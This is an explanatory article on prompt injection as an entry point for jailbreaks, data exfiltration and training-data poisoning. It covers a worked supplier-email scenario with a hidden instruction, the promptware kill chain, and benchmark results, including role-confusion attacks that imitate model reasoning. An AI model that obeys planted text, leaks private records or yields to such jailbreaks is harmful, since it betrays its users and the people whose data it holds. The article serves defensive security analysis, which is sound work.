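# Prompt injection as a starting point for jailbreaks, disclosure of confidential data and training-data poisoning

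## What prompt injection is and three attacks that can follow it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker places an instruction in the text that the model processes, hoping that the model will follow it. The instruction can be entered in the chat box, or it can sit in a web page or email that the model reads while working for somebody else. Injection can lead to three further attacks if other conditions, which differ for each attack, are also met. In a jailbreak, the model does something that its developer trained it to refuse. In a disclosure, it passes confidential data to someone with no right to it. In training-data poisoning, the planted text ends up in the examples from which a later model learns.

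### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates a likely continuation one token at a time. An application therefore has to combine everything the model needs into one sequence, called the context window. This sequence starts with the developer's system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the assistant's job and limits. It then includes the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, and any outside material the task needs, such as documents or search results. *SoK* (2026), a paper that maps the range of injection attacks, writes the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the pieces of data. The developer intends the model to follow s and u and to treat d only as material to work on. An injection puts the attacker's text into u or d and gets the model to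 follow it as an instruction.

The term "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, followed a command in the passage instead. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that people were already building products by adding users' text to a prewritten prompt, and proposed calling the attack prompt injection. The company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, and Willison (2025) credited a Twitter user with coining the term on 13 May.

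Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. A careless site pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type text that the database will run as part of the command. The well-known fix is to send the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. Willison hoped at first for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had both slots, but it could still be attacked through the data slot. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

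In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database executes instructions and stores data as separate operations, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". SQL also has a grammar that lets a program tell a command from a value. Ordinary language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

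Developers tag each stretch of text given to a chat model to show whether it came from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to rank these sources, with system text first, then the developer's, the user's and finally tool output. A model with this training should ignore a command on a web page that conflicts with the user's wishes, and in OpenAI's tests it did so more often. But this is a learned tendency, and nothing enforces it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify the source of text largely by its style. Tag and style match in normal conversations, and the models they examined encode the two as the same signal. When the two conflict, style tends to have more influence than the tag, so a model can treat a command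 on a web page as the user's own words simply because it is written like them.

Some researchers have tried changing the model itself. A standard model represents a token with the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whether the token belongs to an instruction or to quoted text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so that instructions and data are represented differently from the first layer onward. Attacks on the modified models succeeded less often, but some still worked. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which text is data. That is easy in an email program, where the body of a message is always data, but much harder in a general-purpose assistant.

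There is a theoretical limit too. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data alike and has no enforced separation between them. The proof combines three results:

- Shared representations do not allow reliable recovery of where a piece of text came from.
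- Untrusted text enters the same computation that determines what the model does.
- Finite training cannot cover the endless ways of expressing one command.

This leaves room for defences that work nearly all the time, and for models of a different design.

Even perfect labels would not fully solve the problem, because whether a sentence is an injection depends on its context. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document containing a line that asks the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. The assistant should treat that line as text to summarise if the user wants a summary, but as a legitimate instruction if the user has asked it to carry out the document's instructions. The sender matters too, since a request for details of a share offering may be routine from a colleague and an attack from a stranger. A rule that the model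 must never act on anything marked as data would therefore block some of the work that people want done. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the precise definition of "separating instructions from data" among the open research questions.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction, as in the September 2022 examples, where users overrode the developer's wishes.

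The indirect form, in which someone other than the user prompts the model, dates from February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Applications had begun to fetch web pages and documents for their models, so an attacker could leave an instruction where a model was likely to find it, without touching the application. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications. David C gives an everyday example, in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV and the recruiter's scoring system follows it.

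*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as the attacker in direct prompt injection and the victim in indirect prompt injection. Indirect injection can also operate at a different scale, since a single planted page can affect every user whose application retrieves it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes the two by what the attacker controls. A direct attack requires query access, meaning the ability to send the model messages, while an indirect attack requires resource control, meaning the ability to alter something the model will take in.

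These ways of distinguishing direct from indirect injection mostly agree. They conflict in a case Greshake and colleagues describe, where users copy text from a website and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the instruction it contains. This is direct injection if classified by the text's place in the context, since it arrives in the user's message, but indirect if classified by who wrote it and who is harmed.

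### Tools, memory and training

An agent is a language model with tools that let it read and act, such as a browser, a mailbox or a program that runs code, whereas early chatbots could only answer in words. The surrounding software prompts the model, which outputs the name of a tool and what to do with it. The software carries that out and adds the result to the context before prompting the model again. Planted text can enter through any of these results, and instructions in it might lead the agent to use any of its tools.

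Many agents also have a memory, which is text that the software saves in one session and puts back into the context in a later one. An injected instruction that gets into memory outlasts the session in which the model first read it. Researchers call this persistence. Chang and colleagues point out that the system may later treat a note from a stranger's email as trusted guidance, because the note now comes from the system's own memory.

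Unlike memory, which adds text to a model's context, training changes the model's parameters. After the first and largest round of training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. What it learns this way stays in its parameters even when the context is empty. Memory and training are easy to confuse because security researchers also speak of "poisoning" a memory or a document store. Deleting the bad text cleans a memory, but deleting a bad training example doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

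### The follow-on attacks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer trained it or told it to refuse. Whether jailbreaking is itself a kind of injection is disputed. Disclosure happens when confidential data reaches someone not entitled to it, and it is usually called exfiltration when an attacker has the data sent out. Training-data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from, so that its behaviour changes. It can create a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in the input.

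None of the three attacks requires an injection from outside. A user can persuade a model to break its safety rules without any planted text, and a carelessly built system can show one customer another's file. NIST notes that some training datasets are little more than lists of web links, and that an attacker may be able to buy expired domains on the list and change their content.

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so experimenters repeat an attack and report the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. *SoK* formalizes the idea as a probability, Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R is the model's response to the attacker's text x, O is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE is a fixed test that returns true when R achieves O against the system's policy. The attacker looks for the x that maximizes this probability. An experiment can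 try only some of the possible texts, so a low measured rate may mean that the model resists attacks well or that the experimenters tried weak ones.

Success rates also depend on what each test counts as a success, so the same rate can mean different things in different tests. In an experiment on file theft, Ye and colleagues counted a success when the agent had uploaded the file to a remote server. Zverev and colleagues looked only at text and counted any output that violated the original instruction as a success.

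The second figure is the task success rate, the share of trials in which the model completes the user's own task. Without it, an assistant that refused to open any email would look perfectly secure. The rate is useful for studying attacks as well as defences. Chang and colleagues separate attacks meant to disrupt the user's task from attacks meant to leave it intact. The second kind can be worse for the victim, because a user who gets exactly what they asked for has no reason to look further.

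### A supplier's email

Suppose a small firm gives its staff an AI assistant that can read the shared mailbox, look up customer records and send email. An employee asks it to summarise the messages from suppliers. One message, about a late delivery, also contains a paragraph addressed to any AI system that reads it, in text the same colour as the background. The supplier may not know about the paragraph, since someone else may have got into its account.

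The software fetches the messages and adds them to the context, after the system prompt and the employee's request. The context now includes the attacker's paragraph, which has done no harm so far. The model may ignore the paragraph, mention it in the summary as something odd, or follow it.

In the first attack, the planted paragraph asks for something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as a threatening letter to one of the firm's employees, and the assistant writes the letter into its summary. For this to happen, the model has to treat a stranger's text as an instruction, and its training to refuse has to fail too. A model can make the first mistake and still refuse to write the letter. The assistant needs no tool beyond the one that fetched the mail. Because the letter appears to the employee using the assistant, it helps the attacker only if the harm comes from the employee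 reading it or if the text is sent on. Someone who wants the forbidden material for their own use has more reason to type the request directly.

In the second attack, the injected paragraph asks the assistant to look up a customer's record and email it to an address outside the firm. Refusal training may play no part here, because looking up records and sending mail are the assistant's ordinary work. Brodt and colleagues note that injection alone may be enough when the model would normally carry out the request. The attack also depends on three conditions that Willison (2025) names in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The firm's assistant has all three by design. It also needs permission to open that particular record and to write to an unfamiliar address without anyone's approval. If the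 mail system blocked outside recipients, this message would not be delivered even if the model followed the instructions completely. Without that block, the record is sent out, and the employee still receives a good summary of the supplier mail.

The third outcome, training-data poisoning, takes months and depends mostly on people who never saw the email. The company that provides the assistant records sessions and uses some of them to fine-tune its next model. For the paragraph in the supplier's email to affect that model, the company must collect this firm's sessions and select this one for training, and its filters and reviewers must let it through. The example must then teach the model the wrong behavior strongly enough to show despite the rest of the training data.

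Whether the assistant had to obey the paragraph for the poisoning to work depends on how the company builds its training examples. If the new model learns only to imitate the assistant's replies, the damage comes from a reply that obeys the paragraph, and a session in which the assistant ignored it might even do some good. If the new model learns from the whole session, the paragraph enters the training data whether or not the assistant obeyed it.

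The attacker controlled only an email. NIST treats control of a resource and control of training data as different capabilities, and in this ending the supplier company's own data collection turns the first into the second. A loose precedent is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that updated itself in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Tay's users could watch the chatbot change and adjust what they sent, but the author of the supplier's email would have no such feedback and might never learn whether the session was used for training.

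## How analysts separate the injection from the attacks that follow

Getting an instruction into a model's context starts an attack, and analysts classify what follows in different ways. They disagree most about jailbreaking, which some count as a later step, some as a kind of injection, and some as a separate attack on a different target.

### The promptware kill chain

Security analysts use the term "kill chain" for the steps an intruder works through, any of which a defender can try to interrupt. Brodt and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in February 2026. They call a prompt built to behave like malicious software "promptware", and they divide its progress into seven stages:

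1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the context window. This is the prompt injection, direct or indirect.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its refusals. This is jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the text has the model examine its own context for files, tools and connected services that the attack could use.
4. Persistence: the instruction survives the session.
5. Command and control: the application keeps fetching new instructions from the internet, so the attacker can change the goal later.
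6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or an unauthorised payment.

Some of these terms are used differently than in ordinary computing. Privilege escalation usually means moving from a limited account to an administrator's. A language model has no such accounts, so Brodt and colleagues define privilege as the model's willingness to use an ability that it has but was trained, or instructed in the system prompt, to withhold. Reconnaissance also comes later. Network intruders study a target before they break in, whereas promptware explores it from inside, using the model's reasoning.

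An injected instruction can persist in two ways. One in an old email reaches the model again only when a question causes the application to retrieve that email, while one in the assistant's long-term memory reaches it in every session, whatever the user asks.

Attackers can skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once, and Brodt and colleagues offer the model as an aid to thinking rather than a strict classification. In a companion essay, they describe a demonstration against Google Assistant. Researchers put an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation, where it stayed until the user asked about upcoming meetings. The assistant then opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. The attack involved persistence and lateral movement but skipped two stages, reconnaissance and command and control.

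Because of this flexibility, breaking one link in a kill chain stops an attack only if the attack needs that link, which weakens the usual lesson that breaking any link is enough. Preventing persistence would block command and control, which depends on it, but would not stop a thief who can finish in one session without either. Brodt and colleagues recommend assuming that initial access will happen and placing defences at each later stage.

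Brodt and colleagues also have no separate stage for the step between initial access and privilege escalation, in which the model treats a stranger's text as an instruction. They define initial access as ending once the attacker's text is in the context. That may be enough if the text requests something the model would normally do, but the model still has to treat it as an instruction. In their review of 36 incidents and studies, they tend to record this step under privilege escalation, where they mark 22 cases as "instruction override" or "control bypass" and only two as role-play jailbreaks. The number of attacks that reached privilege escalation is therefore not a count of jailbreaks in the narrower sense of broken refusals.

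### Where jailbreaking belongs

The 2025 guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats jailbreaking as the form of prompt injection that makes a model ignore its safety rules altogether, according to SC Media. This classification makes sense if "injection" covers any input that pushes a model away from its intended behaviour.

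OWASP published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the injection entry was widened to cover attacks that cross between text and other media, instructions that persist in memory, and the damage that agents can do. The ten headings listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* include sensitive information disclosure and data and model poisoning but not jailbreaking, which is consistent with OWASP's 2025 definition.

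Willison (2025) argues for distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking in *Prompt injection*, a running collection of blog posts. An entry from March 2024 defines injection as an attack on an application, possible only when the application joins untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking instead attacks the safety filters built into the model.

Usage has drifted from this definition. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, blames the name, because people who have never heard of SQL injection guess that prompt injection means putting a bad prompt into a chatbot. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, moved toward it after an online conversation, having long thought of jailbreaking as a subset of injection.

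The three accounts differ on how to classify a forbidden request typed into a chatbot. For OWASP it is an injection of the jailbreaking kind. For Brodt and colleagues it is a direct injection followed by privilege escalation. For Willison it is a jailbreak and not an injection, at least if the refusal comes from the model's training. That condition matters because most chat products join the user's text to a trusted system prompt, even in this case. Willison acknowledges a lot of overlap. Many safety rules exist only in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and some jailbreaking techniques also defeat the AI filters meant to stop injection. Since the joining of trusted and untrusted text doesn't separate the two attacks in every case, it is more useful to ask which barrier failed, such as the model's training, the system prompt or a filter.

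The choice of definition affects which defenses people buy and build. A filter trained on known jailbreaks learns to spot requests for forbidden material. An email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures contains nothing forbidden, so the filter may let it through. Responsibility for preventing jailbreaks and injections also differs. The company that trains a model can teach it to refuse to write threats, but only the firm that deploys the assistant knows which figures are confidential and who may receive them.

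Combining different attacks also makes measurements misleading. Suppose a model refuses nearly every forbidden request but often forwards files when an email contains instructions to do so. A test that pools both kinds of request under "injection" would produce a success rate that is too high for the first and too low for the second.

Willison also argues that injection is a more serious problem than jailbreaking, because the most common result of a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot. He was judging the models of early 2024, and jailbreaks can do more harm as models become more capable. The argument for using separate terms doesn't depend on which problem is more serious.

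### Three conditions for data theft

For analysing disclosure, Willison's three conditions are more precise than the kill chain. The conditions are untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate externally, and Willison points out that removing any one of them prevents the theft.

It is often hard to keep untrusted content or private data away from an assistant. An assistant that summarises supplier mail has to read what suppliers send. Removing its access to customer records would protect those records, but the mailbox is also private, and earlier turns of the conversation may be too. The remaining option is to block the routes by which the assistant can send data out, which is how AI vendors have usually fixed reported flaws, according to Willison.

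It is difficult to block every route by which data can leave. An assistant can send data through any tool that makes web requests, including one that loads images, or through a link that the user clicks. Developers can restrict the assistant to a list of approved addresses, but Willison describes a case in which an approved Microsoft domain contained an address that redirected elsewhere. An injected instruction might also have the assistant display a false error message that persuades the user to paste encoded data into the attacker's website.

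Analysts can use these conditions to tell when data theft is possible, but not how often it will succeed, because the model may not follow the injected instruction. The conditions also don't cover other kinds of damage, such as an assistant deleting files, which requires no outgoing channel.

In October 2025 Meta published a broader version, the "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison discusses. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

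- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that don't matter much, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label on the permitted combinations from "safe" to "lower risk".

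Neither rule covers the other two outcomes of the supplier's email. The threatening letter requires neither private data nor a channel. The company's recording of sessions for training happens outside the agent, so it wouldn't appear on a list of the agent's abilities.

### The confused deputy

The confused deputy, an older idea in computer security, explains why ordinary access controls don't stop the theft of the customer record. A confused deputy is a program that has some authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* that indirect injection closely resembles this problem. The person who wrote the planted paragraph can't open the firm's customer records, but the assistant can. When it does, the database's access check succeeds because the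 request really does come from a program that has permission.

The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than as a form of code injection, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record notes that the usual remedies for confused deputies don't carry over to language models. One remedy limits a program to the access rights of whoever made the request. This requires the program to identify whose request it is carrying out, which a language model can't reliably do.

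Designers can still limit the assistant's permissions. If it can't open customer records while it is summarising supplier mail, nothing written in that mail can make it send one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C's advice to reduce both the risk and the impact. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

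The confused deputy describes disclosure well but jailbreaking poorly, because a user who talks a chatbot into writing something forbidden hasn't used the chatbot's access to anyone else's property. The idea applies to training-data poisoning only if the deputy is the company's data collection system, which has the authority to add text to a training set and uses that authority to add text written by a stranger.

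### Training falls outside the chain

Brodt and colleagues define promptware as input that manipulates a model "during inference time", when a finished model is running. Both forms of persistence they describe store text outside the model and leave its parameters unchanged. None of their seven stages covers a developer who collects the text and trains a new model on it. Their companion essay mentions malicious instructions in material "incorporated into the AI's learning", but the paper describes only text that enters a model's context.

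*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by the time between planting and effect, which allows it to include attacks on training. An ordinary injection or jailbreak takes effect in the same model call. Other attacks take effect later in the same session, or in a later session through memory. In the last class, the delay is not limited by session boundaries. This class includes backdoors in the model's parameters, which might stay inactive for thousands of sessions before being triggered. It also includes gradual drift, in which behaviour worsens over many sessions without any planted text.

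The classes require different kinds of detection. An auditor can catch a memory attack by comparing what one session wrote with what another session read. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor in a model, because the attack never used the memory, and testing for every possible trigger isn't feasible. Chu therefore criticises surveys that sort attacks by type, since two attacks with the same name may need defences in different parts of the system.

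Chu supports this with a formal proof that a defence that reads only one layer of a system can't detect an attack confined to another. The proof is short because it assumes that the layers share no data, so the attack leaves no trace in what the defence reads. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real attacks stay inside one layer. An injection that ends in a poisoned model crosses layers, because it exists as readable text in a recorded session before it affects any parameters, and a filter could find it there.

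*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, separates the insertion of an attack from its later activation and assigns each attack to one class by its decisive mechanism. If an agent follows an instruction in an email as soon as it reads the email, the attack is an injection. If the attack depends on a later task recalling poisoned memory, it is memory poisoning, and if it depends on a trigger activating an implanted backdoor, it is a backdoor attack. The review records the insertion point separately because the class alone can't show that a backdoor started with a planted email.

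The following table compares the injection with the three follow-on attacks in their typical forms.

| | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Disclosure | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier crossed | The intended division between instructions and data | The model's refusal training or the developer's rules | The limits on who may see the data | The selection and checking of training examples |
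| What must be present | A route for the attacker's text into the context | An ability that the model has but withholds | Private data within reach and a way out | A route into the training set and enough influence on what the model learns |
| Where the effect is stored | The context, and sometimes a memory or document store | The conversation and any output that someone keeps | The recipient's copy of the data | The new model's parameters |
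| How long it lasts | One session, or longer if the text is saved | Usually one session | Indefinitely | As long as anyone uses the model |
| Who is harmed | The user if indirect, the developer if direct | Whoever the output is used against, and the developer | The people or firm the data concerns | Users of the later model and people its actions affect |
| What ends it | Removing the text from the context and every store | A fresh session; better refusal training prevents repeats | Closing the channel stops further loss but recovers nothing | Retraining without the bad examples, or withdrawing the model |

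The last row shows why a firm that has cleaned up after an injection may wrongly think it is safe. Even if the firm deletes the supplier's email and clears the assistant's memory, the attacker will still have the customer record. If the record contained a password, the firm must also change the password.

### A chain in numbers

All the conditions for theft have to hold together, so its probability can be written as a product:

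P(theft) = P(read) × P(obeyed | read) × P(data in reach | read, obeyed) × P(channel open | read, obeyed, data in reach)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. As an invented example, suppose the assistant has a 0.5 chance of reading the supplier's email and, if it does, a 0.1 chance of obeying the planted paragraph. If it obeys, there is a 0.8 chance that private data is within reach, and if the data is within reach, there is a 0.5 chance that an outgoing channel is open. The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%.

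If the firm blocks all outgoing channels, the last factor becomes zero and so does the chance of theft. But the first two factors don't change, so the assistant still obeys the stranger in 5% of cases and might delete a file or put a false bank account number in its summary. Halving any factor halves the chance of theft, so a model that obeyed half as often would reduce it from 2% to 1%.

For an attack that needs a jailbreak, the calculation also includes the chance that the model's refusal fails. Disclosing the customer record skips this stage, so that factor is 1, because there is nothing to refuse. Training-data poisoning needs a different calculation, which multiplies the chances that the injected text is collected, selected, passes filtering and is learned. If the new model learns from whole sessions, the chance that the assistant obeyed the injection may drop out of the calculation.

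Multiplying can give the wrong answer when the figures are overall averages rather than conditional probabilities. Suppose half of all firms are careless: their assistants obey 20% of the planted instructions they read, and their channels are always open. The other half are careful: their assistants never obey, and their channels are always closed. The averages are still 0.1 for obedience and 0.5 for an open channel. But every assistant that obeys has an open channel, so the last factor should be 1, and the true chance of theft is 4%, twice the result from multiplying the averages.

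Published success rates cause a related problem, because one rate may cover several steps. Ye and colleagues count a file theft only when the upload is completed, so their rate already reflects whether the agent obeyed the injection, could access the file and had an open channel. Multiplying this rate by a separate estimate for open channels would count the need for a channel twice.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of theft, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent, because a firm's settings stay the same from one email to the next. If an attacker sends 100 emails and each has an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Suppose instead that the firm either always has both the data and the channel available, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or never has both. Then only reading and obeying vary between emails, and the chance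 of at least one theft in 100 attempts is about 40%. More emails would hardly raise that figure, because in most of the remaining cases the firm never has both the data and the channel available, so the theft can't happen.

Attackers also change their methods when they fail, so an obedience rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is a weak guide. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), summarised by Willison, tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapt to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. If the obedience figure in the example rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance of theft would rise from 2% to 18%.

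### What definitions leave open

A definition can identify a necessary condition, but it can't provide any of these probabilities or guarantee that two people will count the same attacks. In the review by Truong-Le and colleagues, two coders working independently identified 280 and 251 attacks, with only 164 in common. They chose the same class for 79% of the 159 shared records that both had fully classified. The reviewers settled the differences afterwards, but another team could reasonably have reached different totals. Chu's survey relied on a single coder.

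Some apparent findings result from how the attacks are defined. All 19 backdoor attacks in the review activate when a trigger appears, but Truong-Le and colleagues point out that this partly reflects how they defined the class. They also warn that their totals measure what researchers have written about, which may differ from what attackers do. The same caution applies to rankings. OWASP put injection first in 2026 despite few recorded incidents, according to the Infosecurity Magazine headline *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

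Analysis alone cannot establish how the steps affect one another. The kill chain places jailbreaking after injection, but a model might be more or less likely to break its rules for an instruction in a document than for the same request from a user. Finding out requires sending the same forbidden request by both routes and comparing the results.

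## Experiments on injected requests that models are trained to refuse

### How often models follow an injected instruction

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports the largest public measurement, taken from a competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and met a test of concealment. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least resistant. Participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. Resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

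The number of successful attacks can exceed the number of separate weaknesses. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated. Gray Swan, a security company that organises such competitions, removed duplicates before choosing 1,804 attacks for a benchmark of 37 scenarios. In these scenarios an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen, and the attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm such as data theft or unwanted payments.

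Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026), the safety report published with the model, gives results on this benchmark. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most models from other developers.

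Such figures depend heavily on the test. The Decoder had earlier reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, on a previous version of the benchmark. The rate rose to 4.8% after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the testers switched on Anthropic's filters against misuse.

The number of attempts also matters. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have reached about 95% after 15 attempts, so attacks must have almost always failed in some scenarios. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

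Because results on fixed attacks are a weak guide, Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by practising on the test scenarios. The table shows results for Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's injection detectors. The browser test used fixed attacks that testers had developed against an older model.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
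|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use, fixed attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

Anthropic says it deliberately designed the Shade tests to favor the attacker. Real attackers seldom know the exact deployment, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

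A safeguard against misuse seems to have made injection easier, causing the high attack success rates in coding. Anthropic runs a filter that looks for requests related to hacking, and when something triggers it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This was not a controlled comparison, because the filter decided which model answered each request, and the attacks that triggered it may also have been the strongest. Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded about equally rarely against both models.

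Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's October tests. It failed against one direct injection in 10,000 and about one indirect injection in 35.

### Harmless and harmful requests

Most of these tests plant harmful requests, which makes a low success rate hard to interpret. An agent may have ignored the request because it came from a web page, which Ye and colleagues call "role perception". Or it may have been willing to follow instructions from the page but refused this one because it recognised a kind of request it was trained to reject, which they call "attack memorization". An agent that relies on memorization would still follow a planted request that looked innocent.

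Separating a model's resistance to planted instructions from its refusal of harmful requests requires an experiment with four conditions. The request is either harmless or one that the model should refuse, and it is either in the user's message or planted in a document. Suppose a model almost always follows harmless requests from its user, follows harmless planted requests 10% of the time, and follows harmful requests from its user 2% of the time. If the two barriers work independently, the model should follow harmful planted requests about 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that whatever makes the model accept planted text as an instruction also weakens its refusal. A lower rate would suggest that the model is more likely to refuse a harmful request when it appears in a document.

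This design changes one thing at a time. The same principle appears in the title of Salbego (2026), *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, a study of 14 models. Other recent experiments make a similar comparison but vary something else.

*IterInject* (2026) tested 120 cases in which planted text asked an agent to do direct harm and 128 in which it asked the agent to steal data. An automated attacker revised each text in response to feedback. It succeeded in 86 of the 248 cases against GLM-5.1 and in 237 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with two other models in between. On all four models, data theft needed fewer revisions than direct harm, which *IterInject* attributes to the guardrails on tool calls. This result is consistent with openly harmful actions meeting an extra barrier while data theft looks like ordinary office work. But the two sets of cases also differ in ways other than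 how harmful they look, and neither has a baseline of harmless requests.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) keeps the harmful outcome the same and varies how the planted text causes it. Some texts try to change the agent's objective. Others falsify something the agent needs for the user's own task, such as the decision rule, the list of available actions or the current state of affairs. Across five models, falsifying any of these three worked more often on average than changing the objective, and 17.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence. In the supplier's email, the equivalent would be a false statement that an invoice is already approved. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has nothing to refuse in such a text, because it makes no request.

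These results suggest that refusal training helps when the harm is visible in the request but does little otherwise. It is still unknown whether a model is more likely to break its rules when a request comes from a document than when it comes from a user.

### How role confusion works

Ye and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both kinds of request. The tags mark the system prompt, the user, tools, the model's replies and a fifth role, the private reasoning that many models write before they answer. Each role carries a different degree of trust, and reasoning carries a great deal because its purpose is for the model to act on it. Ye and colleagues argue that models judge a role more by style than by tag, so text that resembles a trusted role receives that role's trust. They call this role confusion.

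They tested the claim on six OpenAI models, using the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard collection. To each request they added text that imitated a model's reasoning. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks had succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the imitation reasoning, the average success rate rose to about 60%. The rate exceeded 80% for o4-mini and two models with downloadable weights, and ranged from 17% to 52% across three versions of GPT-5.

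Success depended more on the style of the added argument than on how convincing it was. When the researchers replaced plausible arguments with absurd ones, the success rate barely changed, from 63% to 60%. It fell from 61% to 10% when they kept the argument but removed the stylistic features that made it read like the model's own reasoning.

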